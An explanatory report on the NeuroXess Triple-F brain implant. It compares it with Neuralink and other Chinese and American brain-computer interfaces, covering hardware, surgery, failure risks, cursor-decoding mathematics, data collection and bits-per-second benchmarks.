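| Neuralink | Penetrating | 1,024 in the first version | Battery in the skull |
| StairMed | Penetrating | 64 | Supplied from a cap on the head |
| NeuroXess Triple-F | Subdural | 256 in an earlier device; no confirmed figure for the Triple-F | Rechargeable battery in the chest |
| Precision Layer 7 | Subdural | 1,024 | Outside equipment, through a cable |
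| Neuracle NEO | Epidural | 8 | Outside coil, no battery in the body |
| NeuCyber Beinao-1 | Epidural | 128 | Wireless; battery not specified |
| Synchron Stentrode | Inside a vein | 16 | Outside unit powering the chest implant in early trials |

American surgeons may leave Layer 7 in place for up to 30 days, according to Practical Neurology's *FDA Clears Brain–Computer Interface Device* (2025), so it is not yet a long-term implant. The FDA cleared the electrode film, which still needs a cable, although Precision has called Layer 7 a wireless BCI. Hale (2025), in *Precision Neuroscience study explores first human recipients*, reports that the film has 1,024 electrodes on an area about the size of a postage stamp.

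Channel counts are easy to get wrong because reporters use "electrode" both for a whole thread and for each metal contact on it. China Daily gives Neuralink's first product 64 electrodes and 1,024 channels, which fits 64 threads with 16 contacts each. StairMed's two electrodes and 64 channels work out to 32 contacts per thread. Gong (2026), in *World's First BCI Device Registration Approved*, counts two electrodes in NEO, while Paradromics' *China's Recent Developments and What They Mean for the U.S* counts eight contacts. Both can be right if NEO has two strips of four contacts. Paradromics, which competes with Neuracle, also gives NEO "up to 256 channels", which doesn't fit eight contacts and may belong to another company's device.

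A worse mix-up appears in Farrant's Euronews article, *Paralysed man controls devices with his mind*, which describes NeuroXess's implant as having 64 electrodes, each 1 per cent of the width of a human hair. This is almost certainly StairMed's hardware. *Brain-computer interface gives hope to paralyzed people* (Wei, 2025) uses nearly the same words about StairMed, and *Shanghai's BCI pioneers forge distinct paths to decode the brain* (Shanghai Observer, 2025) also gives the hundredth-of-a-hair figure for StairMed. Extreme thinness matters most for threads that have to enter brain tissue, and NeuroXess's electrodes do not enter it.

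Xinhua's *Brain-computer interface makes breakthrough by deciphering Chinese speech in brain* (2025) reports that surgeons implanted a 256-channel NeuroXess device in August 2024, more than a year before the first Triple-F operation. The Triple-F may well use the same array, but coverage of the operation doesn't give a channel count.

Public institutions have helped develop Chinese implants besides NEO. The Chinese Academy of Sciences worked on StairMed's device, and the Chinese Institute for Brain Research co-developed Beinao-1.

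### What is inside the Triple-F system

Liu describes NeuroXess's array as an ultrathin mesh that the company makes with methods from the semiconductor industry. Usually in this process, engineers spread liquid plastic on a flat wafer and let it harden. They deposit a very thin layer of metal on top and etch it into contacts and wires. They then seal the wires under a second layer of plastic, leaving small openings over the contacts, and peel the finished film off the wafer.

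NeuroXess's array has 64 channels per square centimetre, so its contacts would be about 1.25 millimetres apart if they formed an even grid. The grids that surgeons have long used to locate epileptic seizures have contacts about a centimetre apart, so NeuroXess's array records the same patch of brain in much more detail.

The plastic is probably polyimide, a standard material for such films. Polyimide is at least a hundred thousand times stiffer than brain tissue, based on figures in *The Development and Evolution of Substrate Materials for Brain–Computer Interfaces* (2026), and the film bends easily only because it is so thin. A sheet's resistance to bending is proportional to the cube of its thickness, so a film a tenth as thick bends a thousand times more easily. Holes in the mesh also help it drape over the curved brain without wrinkling. This flexibility is a drawback for penetrating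 electrodes, because a flexible plastic probe tends to buckle when a surgeon pushes it into tissue.

A reinforced lead carries the signals from the film to the chest unit. It has to pass under the scalp and down the neck, like the leads used in deep brain stimulation, an established treatment for Parkinson's disease that sends electrical pulses into the brain from a battery in the chest. Those leads need only a few wires, but a 256-channel array would need hundreds unless electronics near the skull combined the signals first. Liu mentions low-power signal-processing electronics in a titanium case, which could do this, but doesn't say where in the body the case sits.

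The patient charges the battery with a pad placed against the skin, according to Pandaily's *Safe, Wireless, and Fully Inside* (2025). A coil in such a pad produces a changing magnetic field, which drives a current in a second coil under the skin. Tao told Xinmin Evening News, a Shanghai newspaper, in December 2025 that two hours of charging covered the first patient's daily training, which was then an hour in the morning and an hour in the afternoon. Tao also cited an industry rule that charging should not take longer than use. On these numbers the Triple-F just meets that rule, or does better if the battery still had charge left at the end of the day. Someone who relied on the implant from morning to night would need much more use from each hour of charging.

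With the Triple-F, patients have no cable through the skin and don't have to wear a power supply during use. They still need the charging pad and a computer that turns their brain signals into commands, although Qian reports Tao's claim that patients need no external equipment.

### Why the battery is in the chest

Electronics turn nearly all the power they use into heat, and a battery warms up further while it charges. Tao compared this to a phone getting hot on its charger and told Xinmin Evening News that a rise of more than 2°C in the brain would send a person into shock. That is an exaggeration, since an ordinary fever can warm the brain by as much. But an implant can heat the same small spot for years, which may change how nearby nerve cells fire or eventually damage them. Tao's figure matches the limit in the international safety standard for powered implants, which generally allows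 the outer surface to be no more than 2°C above normal body temperature.

The chest tolerates warmth better and has more room for a large battery. Repairs are also easier, because a surgeon can replace a worn-out battery by opening a pocket under the skin of the chest, without operating on the skull.

Tao says Neuralink's implant, which keeps its battery in the head, stays cool by sending less data. He presents this as a sacrifice, but it may be a small one. A decoder based on spikes mainly needs to know when each spike occurred, so the implant can discard most of its measurements before transmitting. Capturing a spike's shape takes perhaps 20,000 measurements a second on each channel, or about 20 million a second across 1,024 channels. That is roughly 80 times as many as 256 surface channels produce at 1,000 measurements a second. Because NeuroXess's surface electrodes produce less data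 in the first place, they would help keep the system cool wherever the battery was.

### The operation

Surgeons at Huashan Hospital implanted the first Triple-F system on 30 October 2025. In such an operation, surgeons first find the part of the motor cortex that controls the hand, often by scanning the patient's brain while he tries to move the hand. Huashan's navigation software cuts the time to locate an implant site from hours to three minutes, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. The surgeons then open the skull and dura, lay the film on the chosen area and close the dura around the lead. Finally, they tunnel the lead under the skin to the chest, connect it to the battery unit and check the signals before closing the wounds.

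Nexithon Technologies reports that the procedure follows the routine for deep brain stimulation and needs no special robot. This could matter commercially, since many large Chinese hospitals already have surgeons who know that routine, whereas Neuralink has to supply a machine to insert its threads. But the surgery in the chest and neck resembles deep brain stimulation more closely than the surgery on the head does. Deep brain stimulation usually needs only a small hole on each side of the skull for a thin probe. A four-square-centimetre film probably needs a wider opening, and the surgeon has to cut the dura and lay the film flat.

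Mao Ying told Xinmin Evening News that it was a "small operation," and the patient left intensive care after a day. It is still brain surgery, though, and relatives who spoke to Wei worried about infection and how long the implant would last.

### Was it the second in the world with a battery?

NeuroXess has promoted the Triple-F as the first BCI with a built-in battery in China and the second in the world, presumably after Neuralink's. Pandaily's *One of Only Two Worldwide, a First in China* (2025) repeats this claim as fact, while Xu's *China completes first clinical case of fully implanted, battery-powered brain-computer interface* attributes it to the company. Qian writes more cautiously that "only a handful of companies" have similar products.

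As worded, the claim is wrong. In 2015, doctors in Utrecht gave a Dutch woman with ALS a BCI with electrodes under the dura and a battery-powered transmitter in the chest, a layout much like the Triple-F's. Tu reports that she used it on her own at home for almost seven years. Tu also describes a person with a spinal cord injury whose fully implanted surface system, with its own battery, still worked at home after five years. Innolitics' *NEUROPACE RNS SYSTEM* lists a battery in the implant and recordings from the cortex for the RNS System, made by the American company NeuroPace, but doctors use that device to detect and treat seizures, and most people would not call it a BCI.

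More narrowly, NeuroXess may be the second company, after Neuralink, to implant a battery-powered system that it designed as a BCI with many channels. The Utrecht system used a modified medical stimulator and only a few electrodes, enough to select letters with a slow "click".

### How implants fail

Infection is the most familiar danger. Bacteria can enter during surgery and form a film on the implant that antibiotics do not easily penetrate, and sometimes the surgeon has to remove the device. An infection near the skin can cause redness, swelling or a wound that will not heal, while one around the brain can cause fever, a stiff neck and confusion. Qian quotes no doctor in support of Tao's claim that a fully implanted system eliminates infection risks "at the physical level". Closing the skin removes one important route for bacteria, but the operation still carries a risk. The first Triple-F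 patient had no reported infection after about two months. That is encouraging, but two months is far too short to judge an implant meant to last for years.

Bleeding usually appears within hours or days as a severe headache, drowsiness or a new loss of function, and a CT scan can confirm it. Doctors have to be especially alert in people with tetraplegia, because a bleed over the hand area might cause no visible change in an already paralysed arm. *Advancing stroke rehabilitation* (2026) puts the risk of bleeding with symptoms at up to 4 per cent for subdural electrodes and the risk of infection at 1 to 3 per cent. Much of the experience with such electrodes comes from epilepsy patients who have them for days or weeks, so these figures are only a rough guide to the risks of a permanent BCI.

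Scarring is slower and harder to recognise. Over months, the signal weakens, some channels stop picking up activity and the decoder needs calibration more often. Engineers can measure each contact's impedance, its resistance to a small test current, but a change in impedance does not prove that tissue has grown over the contact. Tu describes an examination of 980 electrodes that surgeons had removed from three people after about three to six years. Many had damaged coatings, insulation or tips, and the damage did not always match how well the electrode had worked.

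The surface systems with the longest follow-up have held up fairly well. In *Stable Decoding*, 124 of 128 electrodes still gave good signals, and the participant could use the system for three months without recalibration. In Tu's five-year case, impedance settled within six months. The Utrecht woman's control eventually became unreliable, and she stopped using her implant after seven and a half years. The researchers found no technical fault, and her disease had progressed throughout that time.

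A surface film can also shift. If NeuroXess's array moved by 1.25 millimetres, each contact would sit where its neighbour used to be, and the decoder would apply its old weights to the wrong signals. The patient would suddenly find the cursor harder to control. Recalibrating the decoder could fix this if the film still covered the hand area.

Broken leads are a particular worry for the Triple-F because its lead crosses the neck and bends whenever the patient turns his head, which many people with a high spinal cord injury can still do. A broken wire usually causes a sudden jump in impedance on one or more channels, or a fault that comes and goes with head position. Neuralink's implant avoids this risk because it has no lead through the neck. NeuroXess has in effect accepted the risk to keep heat away from the brain.

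A company can also become unable to maintain its device while patients still have it implanted. The American firm Second Sight stopped making its retinal implant in 2019, when more than 350 people had one. Some of them later lost their restored vision when the equipment failed and they could not get it repaired. BCI users would face at least as much risk, because the decoder needs software support and the charger will eventually break. For more than three years, the Utrecht implant was its user's only way to start a conversation. China has more than 200 BCI companies, and Mao told Xinmin Evening News that if a thousand tried to get through the bottleneck of clinical use, only a few would succeed. Patients with implants from the companies that failed would need someone to maintain or remove them.

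### Neuralink's threads

An implant can quickly lose its signal without becoming dangerous, as happened with Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh. Surgeons gave him the device in January 2024, and in the following weeks many of its 64 threads slid out of his brain. Neuralink disclosed the problem that May, and the Wall Street Journal reported that about 85 per cent of the threads had come out of place.

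The threads have one end in the brain and the other in a device fixed to the skull. The brain is soft, floats in fluid and moves with every heartbeat. Air that enters the skull during surgery can also make the brain sink away from the bone. If the brain shifts far enough before the tissue holds the threads in place, they pull loose. Arbaugh noticed this because he was losing control of the cursor, not because he felt an injury.

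Neuralink changed the software rather than operating again. The new version relied more on the combined activity of many cells and less on individual spikes, and Arbaugh's cursor control recovered and then passed its earlier best. This slightly strengthens the case for surface electrodes, because they record combined activity. But the remaining threads were much closer to the cells than any surface contact could be.

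For its second patient, in the summer of 2024, Neuralink took steps to reduce the brain's movement during surgery and to narrow the gap between the implant and the brain. It then reported that no threads had retracted. The Wall Street Journal had also reported a plan to insert the threads about 8 millimetres deep instead of 3 to 5. Neuralink has since given implants to roughly 20 people, by Paradromics' count, and one user's cursor speed reached 11.32 bits per second. The first patient's problem evidently doesn't affect every user so badly, but good cursor control is weak evidence that every thread stayed in place, because Arbaugh regained control even after some of his threads had retracted. StairMed also says it has seen no movement of its electrodes, but it said this only weeks after its first operation.

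### Depth or surface?

Paradromics makes the most direct case for penetrating electrodes. It argues that even a dense surface array provides less information than electrodes that record individual nerve cells, and that full control of a robotic arm will need that extra information. The company sells penetrating electrodes and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the physics supports it. Neuralink's higher cursor speeds also fit the argument, although differences in software and in the users' practice could account for part of the gap.

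In *China's first subdural flexible implantable BCI gains fast-track approval pathway*, Tao told Qi (2026) that NeuroXess's product was "safer, more precise and user-friendly". If he was comparing it with Neuralink's, "more precise" is hard to defend. "Safer" is plausible, because a film on the surface does not cut into the cortex, but Tu warns that surface arrays have different long-term risks, not necessarily smaller ones. The better arguments for NeuroXess's design are that it covers a wider area, its signals may stay stable for longer, and it produces less data to process inside the body.

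The value of those advantages depends on what the patient wants to do. Neuracle won approval for a device that helps people grasp objects and has only eight contacts, all outside the dura. A user who wants to control every joint of a robotic arm would have more reason to accept electrodes in the brain. NeuCyber is developing both kinds of implant. Wang reports that its penetrating system, the 512-channel Beinao-2, was in animal trials by June 2026.

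## Decoding movement from brain signals

Software has to turn the 256 signals from an array like NeuroXess's into the cursor movements the patient intends. This section describes the usual steps for recordings from the brain's surface, though NeuroXess's software may differ in the details.

### From voltages to features

The software first removes interference from the signal, which each channel samples about a thousand times a second. Mains electricity in China alternates at 50 cycles per second and causes interference at that frequency and its multiples, including 100 and 150. Those two fall inside the high-gamma band, so narrow filters have to remove them. Some noise, such as that from a wheelchair motor, reaches every contact at once. Subtracting the average of all channels from each channel removes much of it.

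Another filter keeps only the fast high-gamma ripples, roughly 70 to 170 cycles per second. They swing above and below zero, so their average is close to zero however strong they are. The software therefore squares the filtered voltages, u, before averaging them. With time steps of a twentieth of a second, each step contains 50 measurements:

power = (u₁² + u₂² + … + u₅₀²) / 50

One contact may show ten times the power of its neighbour only because it touches the brain better. To put the channels on the same scale, the software usually takes the logarithm of the power, subtracts the channel's normal level and divides by its normal variation. The result is called a feature. A value of 0 means the channel is at its usual level, and 2 means it is well above that level. With 256 channels and 20 time steps a second, the decoder receives 5,120 features a second, a fiftieth of the original number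 of values.

### A decoder with two channels

Most cursor decoders estimate velocity, not position. The patient can then leave the cursor where it is by relaxing, and a brief error nudges the cursor instead of throwing it across the screen. A simple decoder of this kind is:

vₜ = a vₜ₋₁ + (1 − a) W xₜ

Here xₜ stands for the features at time step t, W for the table of weights and vₜ for the cursor's velocity. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the previous velocity the cursor keeps.

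The weights come from calibration. The man watches a cursor that moves by itself at 10 centimetres a second and attempts to push his hand along with it. Suppose there are only two channels, and they respond like this:

| Attempted movement | Channel 1 | Channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 2 | 1 |
| Left | −2 | −1 |
| Up | 0 | 1 |
| Down | 0 | −1 |

The weights that turn these features back into the right movements are:

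horizontal speed = 5x₁

vertical speed = 10x₂ − 5x₁

Channel 1 does not respond to upward or downward attempts, but it still gets a weight in the vertical sum. This is because channel 2 responds to both rightward and upward attempts, and the decoder uses channel 1 to cancel the rightward part of channel 2's signal. Real signals are noisy and no weights fit them perfectly, so the computer picks the weights with the smallest total squared error.

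Now the man wants to move up and to the right, and the features are 1.2 and 1.4. The sums give speeds of 6 centimetres a second to the right and 8 upward. If the cursor was already moving right at 5 centimetres a second and a is 0.8, its new horizontal speed is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 6 = 5.2. Its new vertical speed is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. Over the next twentieth of a second, the cursor moves 2.6 millimetres right and 0.8 millimetres up.

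This smoothing reduces jitter but delays the cursor's response. With a at 0.8, random jitter falls to about a third, provided the noise in each step is unrelated to the noise in the last. But half a second after the man changes direction, the cursor still has about a tenth of the change to make. The Kalman filter, which BCI researchers have used for many years, balances jitter against delay automatically by comparing how noisy the features were during calibration with how quickly the intended movements changed. Once it settles, it has the same form as the formula above.

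### Clicking

To click, the patient attempts a different movement, such as squeezing his hand, and a second decoder estimates the probability p that he is doing so. A common formula is:

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = b + c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + …

The weights c and the constant b also come from calibration. The probability is one half when s is 0 and about 95 per cent when s is 3.

Even a decoder that wrongly detects a squeeze in only 1 per cent of time steps would produce a false click every five seconds on average. Engineers therefore program it to click only when the probability of a squeeze stays above a high threshold for several steps in a row. This filters out brief errors, but not longer bursts of activity, such as when the patient tries to shift in his chair.

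Attempting a squeeze also changes the features that steer the cursor, so the cursor can slip off a button just as the patient clicks. The software can prevent this by slowing the cursor as p rises. A patient who can't produce a clear click signal can hold the cursor over a button for a set time instead, which is slower.

### What neural networks add

A weighted sum gives each channel a fixed weight. If the features double, the speed doubles, so it is hard to hold the cursor still without also making it sluggish. A neural network can learn to ignore small fluctuations around zero and move the cursor only for larger ones. It can also use the order of events over the past second, or interpret a channel's activity differently depending on whether its neighbours are active.

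Neural network decoders need more training data than linear ones. A linear decoder for 256 channels and two directions has 512 weights, and five minutes of calibration provides 6,000 time steps, which is enough to fit them reasonably well. The first layer of a modest neural network, with 128 artificial neurons, has almost 33,000 weights. A network that size can memorise five minutes of calibration data and then do badly on new signals. To avoid this, engineers can ask the patient for more calibration or train most of the network beforehand on other recordings.

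### Correcting the decoder while the patient uses it

During the first calibration, the man follows a cursor that he does not control, so he has no mistakes to correct. Once he takes control, he reacts to the cursor's errors, and his brain activity changes. Researchers therefore recalibrate the decoder while he uses it.

The method assumes that he is always trying to go straight to the target. Suppose the target is directly to his right, but the decoder produces a velocity of 6 centimetres a second to the right and 8 upward. The software keeps the overall speed of 10 but corrects the direction, recording 10 to the right and 0 upward as the intended velocity for these features. After a few minutes of such corrections, it recalculates the weights.

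At home, nobody sets targets for the man, so the software has to guess what he intended. It can wait until he clicks a button and then assume he was heading for it. If he is typing, a language model can correct the obvious errors, and the software can treat the corrected text as the letters he meant. These guesses are sometimes wrong, and a decoder that keeps learning from wrong ones can get steadily worse.

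Recalibration has to continue because the signals drift. If channel 1's resting level rises by 0.4 overnight, the two-channel decoder will move the cursor right and down, at 2 centimetres a second in each direction, while the man is resting. Measuring the resting level again easily fixes this. A more serious problem occurs if channel 2 stops responding to rightward attempts. An attempt to move right then produces features of 2 and 0, and the cursor heads diagonally downward. The computer needs new examples of attempted movements to correct this.

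Many things can cause drift. The tissue and fluid around the contacts change, especially in the weeks after surgery, and the film may shift slightly. Drowsiness and medication alter brain activity, and the patient may gradually change how he attempts a movement. Penetrating electrodes are more prone to drift because a tiny shift can make them lose one cell's signal and pick up another's. Systems that rely on them have often needed recalibration within hours, while surface systems can work for days, and sometimes much longer, without it.

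Wear on the electrodes is probably not the main cause of such rapid drift, because it happens too slowly to make a decoder fail from one day to the next. Hahn et al. (2025) examined 20 years of recordings from the first 14 participants in the BrainGate trials, an American research programme. On average, the 20 penetrating arrays recorded spikes on 35.6 per cent of their electrodes, with a decline of only 7 per cent over the study.

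Good software can deal with much of the drift. In a post for Springer Nature Communities, the researchers and the user of a speech and cursor implant describe nearly two years of almost daily use at home. The user, Casey, has penetrating electrodes, but the system calibrates itself in the background, and he needs no long daily calibration session or researcher in the room.

### The man behind the "five days"

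The patient in the Financial Times report was 28 and had been unable to move below the shoulders for eight years. The team operated at Huashan on 30 October 2025 and first switched the implant on five days later, around 4 November.

Reports differ on when the five days began. The Xinhua article that the Shanghai Municipal Government republished reports that they began when his training started. Xinmin Evening News reports that he achieved thought control the first time the team switched the device on, five days after surgery. Pandaily also places his first activation and training session on the fifth day after the operation, and Qian counts from surgery too. Xu's wording, "within five days, following initial activation and training", fits either version.

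The five days were almost certainly counted from surgery. The accounts that support this all go back to NeuroXess and Huashan, so they are not independent, but they are more specific than Xinhua's, and neither the company nor the hospital had a reason to change the starting point to make his progress look slower or faster. Xinhua's version may be a translation error. If so, the patient spent the five days recovering from surgery and then learned to use the cursor in his first session.

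According to Pandaily, he browsed the web, clicked on small targets and played videos in that session. He later steered a wheelchair and played video games. NeuroXess has given dates for few of these later steps, but Xinhua reports that by day 17 he had matched an unspecified Neuralink benchmark and controlled smart-home devices and humanoid robots.

By mid-December he could shop online and win at Mario Kart and an online version of Snake. He also beat Tao at a coin-collecting game. Xinmin attributes this to two months of training, but only about six weeks had passed since the first session. At two hours a day, he had trained for at most 80 hours. He had asked for longer sessions and harder games.

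An inflatable glove also let him move each finger of his own hand separately. The decoder has to recognise which finger he is trying to move, and the glove bends it with air pressure. Telling the fingers apart is harder than telling "open" from "close", because the areas of motor cortex that control the fingers overlap, but it is easier than decoding how far and how fast every finger should move at once. The reports do not give an error rate.

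Controlling a robot can require less from the decoder than controlling a cursor, even though it looks more impressive. A humanoid robot's own software keeps it upright and moves its legs, so the patient may only need to choose among a few commands. The same is true of some other demonstrations. China Daily's *Breakthrough in BMI tech aids paralyzed patients* (2025) describes two patients with implants from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a corporate partner. They steered a wheelchair and sent a robot dog to collect deliveries. They also used a robotic arm to pick up a cup and drink from it, which requires finer control unless software guides the arm for the last few centimetres.

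The first Triple-F patient seems to have kept using his implant. Nexithon Technologies gives results for a 28-year-old participant in Shanghai, probably the same man, after more than six months. He was also Deng's opponent in the June 2026 chess match, playing from 800 kilometres away. One of them moved the pieces through a robot, and the other wore a powered glove.

### Is five days fast?

Five days is not surprising, because a basic cursor decoder needs only minutes of calibration. Researchers have known for about 20 years that the motor cortex can produce usable signals long after a spinal cord injury. If the surgeons put the film in the right place and the electronics work, a patient should be able to move a cursor on the day the team switches the implant on.

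NeuroXess had itself been faster the year before. *BMI technology makes breakthrough in simultaneously decoding language and movement* (2025), from Shanghai's science and technology commission (STCSM), describes the company's first movement test at Huashan in August 2024. The participant was a 21-year-old with epilepsy and a lesion in the motor area of the brain. His doctors needed to monitor the lesion and protect the healthy tissue around it, and the 256-channel array also let NeuroXess test its decoder. He played simple phone games by thought two days after surgery. After two weeks of training, he could use common apps, smart-home devices and a wheelchair.

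That test was probably easier in one respect, because the young man may have been able to move his hand. The commission does not describe him as paralysed. If he could move it, the engineers could measure his real movements and match them exactly to the signals. With a paralysed patient, they have to assume that he attempted the movements they asked for, when they asked. The 2025 result matters more for that reason and because the implant was wireless, while its speed adds little to its importance.

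Neuralink's patients started at least as quickly. Neuralink's *PRIME Study Progress Update* reports that its second patient, Alex, controlled a cursor less than five minutes after first connecting the implant to his computer. On the second day of use, he designed a mount for his charger in 3D design software. In October 2025, the same month as the Triple-F operation, a man with motor neurone disease moved a cursor in London the day after his surgery, according to UCLH's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant*.

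Neuralink's later update says that Arbaugh, its first patient, beat the record for cursor control with any other company's implant on his first day of use. Fortune (2024) reports that Elon Musk announced Arbaugh's cursor control in late February 2024, about a month after the operation, but the date of the announcement doesn't show how quickly Arbaugh gained that control.

Reaching a high speed takes longer, but sometimes only slightly. A Neuralink user called Nick passed 10 bits per second within his first week, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). China Daily's *China's BMI tech reaches new heights* (2025) reports that StairMed's first patient could play Chinese chess within three weeks of starting to train.

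How soon a patient gains control through the implant depends mostly on when doctors think it is sensible to switch it on. Waiting five days for swelling to go down may simply be more cautious than waiting one. The time a patient has to spend recalibrating the device after six months matters more to someone who will live with it, but coverage of the Triple-F patient does not mention this.

### Neuralink's 50,000 hours

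Neuralink reported in October 2026 that it had cut this recalibration time for some users. Its trial participants had produced more than 50,000 hours of recordings over about two years. Nexithon Technologies reports that one person contributed 9,000 of those hours.

Most of these recordings were unlabelled. When someone browses the web at home, the implant records their brain activity, but no researcher notes what they are trying to do at each moment. Neuralink used the recordings for self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from data without such labels. One common method hides parts of a recording and trains the network to predict them from the rest. The network gets better at this by learning which cells tend to fire together and in what order. Those patterns can persist when the signal from any one cell changes.

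The trained network, called an encoder, converts the unstable signals into a steadier set of features. A small decoder then learns to turn these features into cursor movements, and it needs only a few minutes of labelled data because it has few weights to fit. Mao, Krishna and colleagues combined the two kinds of training, filling in hidden data and learning from labelled movements, in a method called MOJO. They tested it on recordings that included monkeys reaching for targets.

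Łysoń (2026) reports in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that Neuralink's participants had been spending an average of 55 minutes a week on calibration, usually about 10 minutes a day. With the encoder, some needed only about 10 minutes a week. Some decoders worked well for more than three weeks, and in one experiment a participant could use a decoder that was about 20 months old.

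For those users, the change saves around 45 minutes a week. More importantly, on most mornings they can start using the computer without calibrating first. The results do not show how many participants benefited or what happened to the others. Such an encoder also has more potential to help with penetrating electrodes, because their signals drift faster. NeuroXess's surface recordings may already be steadier, in which case the same technique would save its patients less time.

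Neuralink also tried a "teleporting" mode, in which the decoder guesses which object on the screen the user wants and moves the cursor there at once. This could be much quicker than steering, as long as the software knows where the buttons are. It would help less with drawing, or in a game where the user needs to control the cursor's whole path.

### SimLife

NeuroXess now plans to collect a large dataset of its own. On 16 November 2026 it published results from SimLife, a test site where a patient practises everyday tasks in travel, home, social and work settings. According to Nexithon Technologies, the AI-assisted travel task behind NeuroXess's 84 per cent figure requires the patient, identified only as Mr Song, to leave a flat, steer his wheelchair through a gate, find a shelf in a shop and pay for something.

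The company says SimLife can train 20 people at once and collect about 18,000 hours of data a year. That is 900 hours per place, or about two and a half hours a day all year, close to the two hours a day that the first Triple-F patient trained. That total is feasible, but only if NeuroXess can keep all 20 places filled with people who have implants. At that rate, it would need almost three years to collect as much data as Neuralink already has.

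An hour of recording at SimLife may be more useful than an hour at home, because the site can also record where the wheelchair is, what is on the shelf and which task the patient is doing. These details give engineers many of the labels that ordinary home recordings lack. NeuroXess wants to use the data for a model that combines the patient's intention with his surroundings and the stage of the task. If the wheelchair is approaching a gate, for example, the model can treat "go through" as more likely than "turn left", so a weaker brain signal will be enough to select it.

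A model trained this way could become too dependent on the site. It might learn that people in the practice shop nearly always go to the same shelf, then make poor predictions in a real shop. It could also appear to decode the patient's intention while mainly predicting the next step of a familiar routine. Researchers could check this by having patients change their minds halfway through a task, without entering the change into the software.

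Xinhua reports that Huashan Hospital's partner companies can also train their models on iBrain, a shared collection of brain recordings from several hospitals. Because Huashan is a public hospital, this is also a form of state support. Xinhua describes iBrain as an EEG dataset, and EEG usually means recordings from the scalp. If iBrain contains mostly scalp recordings, it will be more useful to companies that make headsets than to NeuroXess.

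### Can a decoder move from one person to another?

So far, a decoder trained on other people can reduce the calibration a new patient needs, but can't replace it. The clearest evidence comes from *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025), which describes a large neural network trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from penetrating electrodes. *Neural Data Transformer 3*, a poster on the same model, reports that the recordings came from more than 30 monkeys and six people. After this training, the network needed less data to decode new movements in new individuals. Once there were more than about 90 minutes of data for the new task, a network trained from scratch did just as well.

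The head start could be valuable, since a patient would rather calibrate for five minutes than ninety. But those tests used existing recordings. In live use, the patient sees the cursor and reacts to its errors, and improvements on old recordings do not always carry over. Neuralink's results are less encouraging so far. SecurityLab's *Рекорд мозга* (2026) explains that the company's encoder learned from each participant's own recordings, and Łysoń reports that models trained on several participants together have not yet improved live control.

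Training a decoder on data from many patients is difficult because a recording channel in one patient has no exact counterpart in another. Language models can learn from millions of writers because a word is spelled the same way whoever types it, but patients' brains fold differently, their surgeons place the electrodes in slightly different spots, and their injuries differ. Penetrating electrodes are even harder to match between patients because each one records only the few cells next to it.

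Surface recordings might transfer more easily, because each contact averages over a larger area and the broad layout of the motor cortex, with the hand area between those for the arm and the face, is similar in most people. Precision Neuroscience is collecting data that could test this. Its new atlas, according to Nexithon Technologies, combines more than 180 hours of recordings from 70 patients at 12 medical centres into a single anatomical map. That is only about two and a half hours per patient, so the atlas can be used to compare many brains but not to track how one person's signals drift over months. Neuralink has thousands of hours from a few people, which is better suited to tracking drift than to comparing brains.

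Other companies are also trying to solve this problem. Fierce Biotech's *Synchron and Nvidia set sights on AI model* describes a plan to train a general model on recordings from Synchron's implants. According to iXBT.com (2026), Neuralink plans to pool its participants' data and eventually reduce calibration to a single step or none. If NeuroXess solved the problem, the hours Mr Song spends in a practice shop would make the implant easier for other patients to use. Until then, every new patient will have to spend some time training the decoder from scratch.

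## Measuring how well the implant works

Researchers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. NeuroXess has announced one such figure, 5.2, along with several percentages, a delay in milliseconds and a long-distance chess game. Only the bit rate is calculated with a standard formula, and even that is hard to interpret without knowing how the company ran the test.

### Scoring a grid of squares

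In the usual test, one square in a grid lights up at random. The user moves the cursor there and selects it, and then another square lights up. ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?* gives the scoring formula, which comes from a group at Stanford University:

B = log₂(N − 1) × max(C − I, 0) / t

B is the score in bits per second, N is the number of squares, C and I are the numbers of correct and incorrect selections, and t is the time in seconds. The logarithm is the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to single out one square, so a choice among 1,024 is worth ten bits. The two subtractions are there because the formula also works for on-screen keyboards. One is subtracted from N because one key is for deleting, and I is subtracted from C because a typist has to press that key after every mistake, so each error cancels a correct selection. A user who makes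 more errors than correct selections scores zero.

Neuralink's version of the test is a game called Webgrid, which ElonX describes in two sizes, 30 by 30 and 35 by 35. The larger grid has 1,225 squares, so each net correct selection is worth log₂(1,224), or about 10.26 bits. If a user makes 40 correct selections and 10 wrong ones in a minute, the score is:

10.26 × (40 − 10) / 60 ≈ 5.1 bits per second

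A score of 5.2 therefore takes about 30 net correct selections a minute, or one every two seconds. A score of 10 takes about 58, or roughly one a second. On other grids, the same scores describe quite different performances:

| Grid | Bits per selection | Net selections a minute for 5.2 | Net selections a minute for 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 by 6 | 5.13 | 61 | 117 |
| 30 by 30 | 9.81 | 32 | 61 |
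| 35 by 35 | 10.26 | 30 | 58 |

Smaller squares are harder to hit, so the formula rightly gives more credit for them, but the extra credit does not exactly match the extra difficulty. Suppose someone makes 45 net selections a minute on the 6 by 6 grid and 30 on the 35 by 35 grid with the same implant. The scores would be 3.8 and 5.1. A company could therefore try several grids and announce the best result.

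How the user selects a square also affects the score. Some systems decode a click, while others require the user to hold the cursor still on the square for a set time. ElonX says the second method generally gives lower scores. At 58 selections a minute, a half-second hold would take up almost half the time available for each selection.

Random clicking will not produce a good score on a large grid, because nearly every click would be wrong. Luck has more effect when the best run is chosen as the result. A user who scores between 4 and 5.2 on different attempts can truthfully report a best score of 5.2, but their average will be well below that.

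### NeuroXess's 5.2

Mao Ying of Huashan Hospital told Qian in December 2025 that the first Triple-F patient had reached 5.2 bits per second "in standard tests" after systematic training. Xinmin Evening News also mentions a standard test. Neither article names the test or gives the number of targets, and NeuroXess does not appear to have published either detail. It is also unclear whether the patient selected each target by clicking or by waiting on it, or how long the run lasted.

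Pandaily calls 5.2 bits per second his "peak" speed, so it was probably his best result rather than his average. He had been using the implant for about six weeks. If the grid was 35 by 35, he was selecting a small square every two seconds. If it was 6 by 6, he was selecting a much larger one every second. Either would be useful to a man who cannot move below the shoulders, but the first takes more precision and the second more speed.

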